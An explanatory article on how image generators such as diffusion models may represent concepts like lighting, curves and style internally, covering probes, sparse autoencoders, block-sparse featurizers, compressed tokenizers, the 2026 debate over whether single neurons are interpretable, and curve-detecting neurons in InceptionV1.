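# How image generators represent visual concepts such as lighting, curves and style

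## How an image generator works and where a concept could be held

An image generator is a trained network that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Developers train them on large collections of captioned pictures and score them only on how well they remove noise. Developers don't build in components for edges, perspective or Impressionism, yet the networks produce pictures with fairly consistent perspective, and passable Impressionism on request. Researchers have therefore searched inside the networks for whatever represents these properties.

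Given the prompt "a living room at night with one lamp", an image generator might produce a picture with a lamp on the left, a bright patch of wall beside it, and a chair whose shadow stretches to the right. Some part of the network might represent "light from the left", or the network might get the shadows right using thousands of separate regularities about how chairs look near lamps, with no single part responsible. A concept, such as "light from the left", is a property that people recognise in pictures and can name. An internal unit is any part of the network that somebody proposes as representing one concept. To judge such a proposal, it helps to know what parts the network has.

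### Learning to remove noise

Training begins by spoiling pictures. In the standard recipe, from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the training program takes a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes it with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a picture-sized array of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25. The formula keeps half the brightness, 0.4, and adds 0.87 times the noise. If the noise at that pixel is −1, the pixel's brightness becomes about −0.47. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the original picture's strength remains.

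The network receives the spoiled picture and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ is its weights. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the true noise and the estimated noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pictures, random noise and random steps. Ho and colleagues derived this formula from a longer one that weights the steps unequally, then dropped the weights because the pictures improved. On a benchmark of tiny photographs, a standard error score fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The change also shifts training effort from the nearly clean pictures to the very noisy ones, which are harder.

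That loss has no explicit term for lighting. But if a partly noised image shows a chair that is bright on its left side, the floor to its right is probably dark, and a network that uses this fact will estimate the noise there more accurately. If training does produce an internal unit for light direction, it does so because the unit helps reduce the loss in cases like this.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards:

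$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

In words, each denoising step estimates the noise, subtracts a fraction of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. The number $\alpha_t$ describes how much signal a single step preserves, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to step $t$. The 2020 system needed 1,000 steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used 50 with the open model Stable Diffusion 1.4. The same network with the same weights performs every step, so one part of it may do different work in early and late steps.

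Many newer systems train with a variant called flow matching. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1. The network outputs the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the picture to the noise and equals $(\epsilon - z_t)/(1-t)$. Since $z_t$ and $t$ are known, an estimate of the velocity can be converted into an estimate of the noise, and the two losses differ only in how heavily they weight each noise level. Esser and colleagues reasoned that the velocity is harder to predict in the middle of the range, because at either end the best prediction is just an average. Of the 61 training formulations they compared, the one that ranked best overall trains more often on the middle.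 *ConceptAttention* (2025) uses the convenient and mostly harmless shorthand of calling such systems diffusion models.

### The latent image and the prompt

Running a large network over every pixel again and again takes a lot of computation, and most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail that nobody notices. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller array, the latent image, and a decoder that turns this array back into a close copy. They then trained the diffusion model on latent images only. Stable Diffusion works this way. Its encoder turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) into a 32 by 32 grid with 4 numbers at each position (4,096 in all). The grid keeps the picture's layout, so its top left corner decodes to roughly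 the top left corner of the picture.

The effects of compressing an image into a latent include smoothed textures, blurred edges and garbled small lettering, according to Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, surveys a newer family of generators that skip the latent image and work on pixels. Nearly all large image and video generators still operate on latents, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

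The latent image is another place to look when answering the lamp question. A researcher who finds light direction in a generator has to check whether the diffusion network computed it or the latent image already contained it in a directly readable form. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that kind of check for depth in Stable Diffusion.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separately trained network that usually stays fixed. It turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). According to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), early systems used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Later ones used the language model T5, and the most recent often use a large chat-style language model. If the prompt says "lit from the left", the text vectors encode that phrase, so finding it there is unsurprising.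 The living room prompt is more interesting because it doesn't say which side the light comes from. That depends on the starting noise, and whatever fixes it has to arise during denoising.

Many systems also run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right)$$

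At $s = 1$ this is the ordinary estimate, and larger values push the picture harder towards the prompt. Classifier-free guidance produces two sets of internal numbers at every step, one from a run with the prompt and one from a run without it. Tinaz and colleagues recorded both but concentrated on the run with the prompt because they guessed it would match concepts people can name better.

### Attention and the two common designs

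Inside the network, each position of the latent image has its own vector. Attention is the operation that lets these vectors exchange information:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are tables with one row per item, and each row is that item's vector multiplied by a learned weight matrix. The product $QK^T$ contains a score for each pair of query and key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each item's output is the average of the values under these weights.

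In the cross-attention used by Rombach and colleagues, the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the prompt. A position on the tabletop might give a weight of 0.7 to the token "lamp" and spread the rest over other words. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the picture, so a position under the chair can take in information from the lamp across the room. That makes self-attention an obvious candidate for where the model represents lighting. Each attention layer runs several copies of the operation, called heads, in parallel. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight per layer.

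The older of the two common network designs is the U-Net, which Ho and colleagues brought into diffusion models. It consists mostly of convolutions, small filters that combine each position with its near neighbours. It shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the grid at the self-attention layers shrinks from 64 by 64 positions with 320 numbers each to 8 by 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, then grows back.

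Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. They cut the latent image into patches and treated each patch as a token. With patches of 2 by 2, a 32 by 32 latent gives 256 tokens. The largest model passes them through 28 blocks, keeping all 256 tokens and 1,152 numbers per token throughout. That model took category labels rather than sentences as input. Esser and colleagues added text by joining text tokens and image tokens into one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights but share the attention operation, so information flows in both directions between text and image.

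Zeng and colleagues report that most leading text-to-image systems now combine a diffusion transformer with flow matching. But much of the research on internal units uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are U-Nets. Its findings don't necessarily apply to diffusion transformers, which have no direct counterpart to a U-Net's narrowest layer, for example.

Evidence also comes from other kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns one random vector into a picture in a single pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs. Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for text-to-image work, according to *ResDiT* (2025). Token-by-token generators compress a picture into a sequence of codes and produce the codes one after another, much as a language model produces words.

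### The parts, and the tools for testing them

An **activation** is the set of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing one input. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a self-attention layer with 16 by 16 positions and 1,280 numbers per position has an activation of 327,680 numbers for one picture at one denoising step. The network runs again at every step, so the same layer produces a sequence of activations. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) call this sequence a trajectory.

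A **neuron** is one coordinate of an activation, such as number 412 of 1,280. It has a value at each position, so we can draw its values as a small map over the picture. If the map were bright wherever the lamp's light falls, neuron 412 would be a candidate unit for "lit surface".

A **direction** is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. For example, if a layer has three neurons with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and a direction has weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the value along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

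A **linear probe** is a linear predictor trained to read a property off the activations. For light direction, a researcher would collect pictures with known lighting and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive when the light is from the left, where $a$ is the activation. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers, because they measure the network without affecting it. They worked on image classifiers, which name what is in a picture rather than generate one. In one such classifier, probes for the object's category were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time near the output. No layer can hold more information about a picture than the picture itself, so the later layers only put that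 information into a form that a linear formula can use.

However, a probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before training, with its weights still random, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A high probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained copy of the network. Chen and colleagues made that comparison for Stable Diffusion.

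An **intervention** changes an activation to see whether the picture changes as predicted. The simplest kind adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Tinaz and colleagues added a scaled style vector at every position of a layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Doing this during the middle denoising steps changed the picture's style but not its composition. They found the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few of its many features.

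A **LoRA adapter** works on the weights instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds about 1.6 million weights. If $B$ is 1,280 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,280, the adapter has 10,240 weights, about 0.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Removing the adapter later restores the original network exactly.

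*PractiLight* (2025) uses an adapter to look for the attention heads most involved in lighting. The researchers trained an adapter for relighting on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how large $BA$ had become in each head, assuming that the heads that changed most have the most to do with light. To test this, they copied features from a target picture into those heads while generating another picture, then did the same with the heads that had changed least. They concluded that the heads that changed most were the right ones. The copying test matters because an adapter can add a skill that the original network lacked, so the adapter's success alone shows only that a small change to the weights is enough to produce the skill.

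### Three questions for any proposed unit

Anyone who claims to have found the unit for "light from the left" owes an answer to three questions:

- Can a researcher read the property off it?
- Does changing it change the picture as predicted?
- Does it pick out what people mean by the word?

Suppose a probe distinguishes left-lit from right-lit living rooms 95% of the time, and does far worse on an untrained copy of the network. The side the light comes from can then be read from the trained network's activations. But if nearly all of these rooms are daylight scenes with one window, on the side the light comes from, the probe may have learned "window on the left". Pushing the activation along the probe's direction might then add a window without moving the shadows, or do nothing at all. The probe would also be nearly useless on a night scene with a lamp and no window.

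In real networks, a probe can score above chance for a concept that the network's internal representation lacks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested this with classifiers whose representation was constructed to exclude the concept. When the concept had no correlation with the classifier's main task, probes for it scored about 50%, which is chance. Their scores rose as the correlation in the data grew.

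The push may also do nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed studies, mostly of language models, that used interventions to test whether models use the features that probes identify. Some found that they do, while others found that they often don't. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which deals with token sequences rather than images, traced part of the problem to probes putting some of their weight on directions that predict the concept well but have little effect downstream. Removing those directions made interventions work much better and barely hurt detection.

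Pushing the activations does sometimes work. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested three video diffusion models on a rolling ball. The researchers kept only the random seeds for which the ball rolled left, reran them with the same noise, and pushed the activations along the probe's "right" direction. This reversed balls in all three models. Asking for rightward motion in the prompt reversed 30% in one model and no more than 4% in the other two. Left versus right was the easiest target for which they had a usable direction, so the result may overstate how well the method works. The test also doesn't show whether the direction represents "moving right" in general or something narrower about balls. For the lamp, the equivalent test would push along one direction in pictures of rooms, faces and fruit, and check that the highlights and shadows swap sides in all of them while the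 colour of the wall stays the same.

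## What counts as an internal unit: a neuron, a direction, a group of directions or a token

The lamp test pushes an activation along one direction, which only makes sense if the network represents light direction that way. It might instead use one neuron, several directions that mean something only in combination, or one entry in the short list of codes into which some systems compress a picture. Researchers use a different tool to look for each kind of unit, and each tool mostly finds the kind it was designed to find. Since October 2026, they have also been arguing about whether the field gave up on neurons for bad reasons.

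### Neurons

Neurons are the easiest units to identify because they are already part of the network, so finding them takes no extra training. Using them as the unit assumes that training aligns concepts with individual neurons, so that one neuron represents "lit surface", for example, rather than part of that concept mixed with parts of several others.

There is a decent reason to expect this of some neurons. Most transformer blocks contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, for example by replacing negative values with zero, which makes each neuron a distinct unit of the computation. Each block adds its output to the vectors that blocks pass to one another, known as the residual stream. No such function acts on the coordinates of these vectors one at a time, so a network with all the axes rotated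 could work about as well. In the recent arguments about language models, "neuron" means an MLP neuron.

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is a well-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 had many others. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when researchers first studied the network, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer.

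The standard explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A space of 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 0.03. The network can tolerate that much interference as long as few concepts are present at once. As a result, any single neuron takes part in many concepts, and the combination is more or less accidental.

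Small artificial networks behave this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons. By the time Anthropic (2023) published a study of a small language model, its researchers had concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, so they looked for directions instead.

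### Directions

With labelled pictures, a linear probe will find a direction. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It relies on three assumptions instead: each concept has one fixed direction, an activation is the sum of the concepts present, and few of them are present at a time. In the form that Anthropic used, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

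Here $a$ is the activation and $f$ is a long list of feature strengths, usually far longer than $a$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activation. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The columns of $W_d$ have length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths tiny. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

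Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts: light from the left, a window on the left, and snow. The network gives them directions evenly spaced around a circle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder weights equal these directions and the offsets are zero, each feature's strength is the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, or zero if the product is negative.

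| Present in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Light feature | Window feature | Snow feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left window | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left light and left window | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both a window and snow, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them, but the autoencoder's features do. When two concepts appear together, the correct two features activate at half strength. When all three appear, they cancel and every neuron in the layer is at zero. Superposition therefore fails when too many concepts appear at once.

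Suppose that most of the training pictures are the daylight rooms that could mislead a probe, where left light nearly always comes with a left window. The activation for the light and window together, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1. Rebuilding it exactly from the two separate features takes a strength of 1 on each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Adding a fourth feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) reduces the penalty to $\lambda$, so the loss is lower with a single feature for "daylight through a left window". Because a sparse autoencoder is trained to describe activations briefly, it may well combine things that people keep apart.

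The number of features the tool may use also matters. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this number to a knob that sets the resolution, because fewer features give a coarser view of the network and more give a finer one. It also reports that the learned features were largely universal across different models, which would be good evidence that the features belong to the networks and not to the tool.

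Later evidence points the other way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The choice of autoencoder explains some of this, since versions with the $\lambda$ penalty agreed more than versions that keep the $k$ largest strengths. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found severe instability in vision models too, and in *Archetypal SAE* they reduced it by forcing every feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. If a feature disappears when the random starting weights change, it's hard to call it a part of the network, though different sets of features may both be useful for describing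 the network.

Autoencoders also leave out some of what the activations contain. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually lowers its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old and may not hold for image generators. In diffusion models, at least, some of the directions clearly affect the image, as Tinaz and colleagues' style vector did.

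### Groups of directions

A single direction works well for a property that comes in amounts, such as how blurry a picture is, but badly for one that goes round in a circle, such as the orientation θ of an edge. If a network put orientation on a line from 0° to 360°, edges at 1° and 359° would sit at opposite ends, though they look almost the same. With two directions, the network can use $\cos\theta$ as the amount along one and $\sin\theta$ as the amount along the other, so that the orientations form a loop on which 1° and 359° are neighbours.

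A sparse autoencoder splits the loop into separate features. It might use eight, one for every 45°, so that an edge at 20° weakly activates two of them and no single feature represents orientation as a whole. Light direction could also form a loop, since a lamp can stand anywhere around a chair. If it does, moving the activations in a straight line from "left" at (−1, 0) to "right" at (1, 0) takes them through (0, 0), which represents no particular light direction. To move the light around the chair, a researcher would have to move the activations along the loop.

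In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun of the company Goodfire describe an autoencoder built for such cases. Its features come in blocks, and it limits how many blocks can be active at a time but not how features mix inside a block. In the simplest version, the encoder computes all the strengths, measures the length of each block, and keeps the longest few. If three blocks of two hold (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 2), their lengths are 5, 1 and 2, and an autoencoder allowed one block keeps all of (3, 4). An ordinary autoencoder allowed one feature would keep the 4 and lose the 3. The blocks also work without ReLU, which makes sense because a loop needs negative values and ReLU would leave only a quarter of it intact.

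Fel and colleagues first tried this on artificial activations made by adding up points from known curved shapes. The blocks recovered the shapes far better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did, even when the researchers picked the autoencoder's best directions for the comparison. They then trained the tool on two real networks. In DINOv3, a vision model that analyses pictures but doesn't produce them, one block covered arches, and moving through it led smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. In the classifier InceptionV1, a block represented the orientation of curves as one continuous loop, where neurons and autoencoder features had each shown only pieces of it.

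The other network was Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. One of its blocks corresponded to pretzels, and stepping across the block's space produced pretzels with different twists and braids. Another block did the same for hats. Most of the research on units doesn't include this kind of intervention on a generator. But the hats' brim angle, crown shape and orientation all varied across the same grid, so the block captures how hats differ without necessarily giving a separate control for each feature. Both blocks also represent types of object, whereas a lighting block would have to work on pretzels and hats alike.

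Fel and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions a concept needs. They gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it effectively used. The average across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 was between two and four, which they interpret as showing that most visual concepts are multidimensional. The tool could have returned one-dimensional blocks and mostly didn't, which is some evidence for their interpretation. But a block that combined three unrelated directions would get the same score as one that captured a real three-dimensional concept, so the interpretation depends on the blocks being as coherent as the examples. The count covers only DINOv3, not the generator.

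### Tokens

The last candidate is a token in the compressed picture. In an ordinary latent image, each token describes one patch, so it can represent the bright bit of wall beside the lamp but hardly the direction of light in the whole room. In the last few years, researchers have built tokenizers (networks that compress a picture into a list of codes) that don't arrange these codes in a grid. Because the list is very short, its tokens have to carry information about the whole picture, and each of them can.

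Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, studied a tokenizer that uses 32 tokens for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Each token is one of 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits, so the picture shrinks to 48 bytes. They copied single tokens from one picture's list to the same position in another's and decoded the result. Some positions had recognisable effects. Changing the token at one position altered how blurred the background was, and changing the token at another altered the lighting. These effects emerged even though the tokenizer was trained only to reproduce pictures faithfully.

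New pictures can also be made without training a generator, by repeatedly adjusting a list of tokens so that the decoded picture better matches a text prompt, according to CLIP. So the decoder already contains much of the information about pictures that a generator needs.

This assumes that a position in the list of tokens means the same thing in every picture. That can only be roughly true, because the decoder processes all 32 tokens together, so the effect of one can depend on the others. "Lighting" is also an imprecise description of what changed. A token that makes a picture brighter is useful, but a unit for "light from the left" has to move the shadows. Finally, the finding is about what a compressor's codes contain, whereas most current diffusion models work on grids and have no token of this kind to swap.

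Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the order of the tokens in advance. Their paper, *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, borrows from principal component analysis, which describes data with a first component that covers as much of the variation as possible, then a second that covers as much of the rest as possible, and so on. During training they cut off the list of tokens at a random point and had the decoder rebuild the picture from the tokens before it, so the early tokens had to carry whatever matters most to the picture. At first the tokens mixed up what was in the picture with how much fine detail it had. Wen and colleagues separated the two by using a diffusion model as the decoder, which can fill in detail itself. The tokens are ranked by how much each one changes the picture. People's words for pictures don't follow that order, and light direction, for example,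 might be spread over tokens 3, 7 and 12.

### Cammarata's case for going back to neurons

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped make the case against treating neurons as the internal unit, which is partly why the 2026 essay drew such a strong reaction. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Its conclusion that networks are "already clean" depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

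One claim is that researchers misread the famous examples. They used to study a neuron by having a program synthesise the picture that excites it most. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news account of the essay, the program filled these pictures with whiskers and fur because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to real photographs and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. They concluded that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. This is a much better description than "cats and cars" because it predicts responses to new images that can be tested, such as pictures of martini glasses.

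The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. Leiphone explains that, on the new account, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical things that squarely face the camera, including cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind, and it's a little alarming that so much rested on one example. Still, losing the example doesn't show that superposition is absent, and the evidence from small artificial networks doesn't depend on it.

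The retraining experiment is the essay's best evidence. Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture for the hard-to-interpret neurons in its last layer. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training pictures and network size, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed broadly interpretable. So a classifier of this size doesn't need superposition to do its job. However, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the people making it were hoping for a particular answer.

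An older attempt to make neurons more readable gives some reason for caution. Anthropic redesigned the nonlinear function in a language model, which made more of its neurons readable but reduced its performance. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the researchers came to suspect the step helped partly by letting superposition back in through small activations. A neuron can appear to represent one thing when it's strongly active and still carry other information when it's only slightly active. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation one counts.

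Leiphone describes a test in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, the ten neurons should have become mixtures of unrelated features. Instead they became broader, with one neuron for curves and loops replacing ten narrower curve detectors. This fits poorly with the result from the artificial 30-neuron network, which represented 400 features. The difference may lie in the task. The artificial network had to keep hundreds of unrelated items apart, while a classifier loses little by confusing two orientations of a curve. Image generators are arguably a harder case, since they have to draw the curve at the right angle. None of the researchers named here has tried this test on a generator.

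Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things as well. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but knowing how the mixture formed doesn't help someone change the flowers without also changing the broccoli.

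### Does it hold for larger networks?

The essay's broadest claim is about modern language models, and other people have checked it a good deal. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already provided some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as autoencoder features do.

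In a November follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

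In the same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel, which seem as unrelated as the cat and the car. In both cases it adds the word "John", which appears in the names John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged by what they add, neurons combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Researchers studying image generators should therefore also look at how a neuron changes the picture, because the images that activate it may seem unrelated on their own.

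Critics mostly accept the measurements but doubt the conclusion. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss for each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. That is too many to serve as an explanation, even if each neuron has a clear label. A 2.9% rise is also not obviously small, because a slight rise in loss can undo a large amount of training when a model is already good. Bushnaq made the same point about sparse autoencoders.

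testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. A label that fits ordinary text may fail on the strange input that people most want explained. For a generator, the equivalent would be scenes unlike the training pictures, such as a room with two suns.

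*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers doubted the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his view that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton's is about whole networks and Cammarata's is about individual neurons.

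None of the evidence in this argument comes from an image generator. To extend it, somebody would have to audit the MLP neurons of a diffusion transformer at many denoising steps, because a neuron with one clear function at step 5 may have another at step 45. Even if those neurons proved interpretable, directions would still be useful units elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Sparse autoencoders for diffusion models usually read the outputs of whole blocks, which feed that stream. If Linsefors is right, the neurons inside a block could be readable while the vectors between blocks still had to be separated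 into directions.

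## Curves and shape

The case for treating single neurons as units is strongest for curves. A group that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah expected to spend a week studying ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 but spent months. Later work has mostly added to their account rather than corrected it. Whole shapes are harder to study because most of the evidence comes from networks' outputs, not their internal units.

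### Edges, curves, contours and shapes

An edge is a short stretch where brightness or colour changes abruptly, such as a centimetre of the line between a grey cat's ear and the white wall behind it. A curve is a line or edge whose direction changes steadily along its length, like the top of the cat's back. The contour is the complete line around the cat, including the corners at the tips of its ears. The whole shape is how the parts fit together, with the ears on the head and the head at one end of the back.

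A cat's fur is an example of texture, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) define in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* as a pattern that repeats in patches of various sizes. If you cut up a photograph of a honeycomb, each piece still looks like honeycomb. The paper defines shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, including distinctive local parts as well as the silhouette. An iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular silhouettes, so only their local parts distinguish them.

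A network could detect curves very well and still name the cat by its fur. Curve detection and shape preference therefore need separate evidence.

### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

The ten neurons are in mixed3b, the fifth layer of the network. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

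Researchers used a program to synthesise the picture that most activates each neuron. The program produced curves every time, even when they rewarded it for variety. Everything in such a picture is there because it activates the neuron.

In photographs, neuron 379 responded most strongly to clean curves in its preferred orientation and less to curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Curves more than 45° away from that orientation suppressed it most.

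Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and angle of the curves in them, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied both. Some of these drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Colour and filling made little difference. Tight curves excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did. This makes geometric sense because a tight arc contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them.

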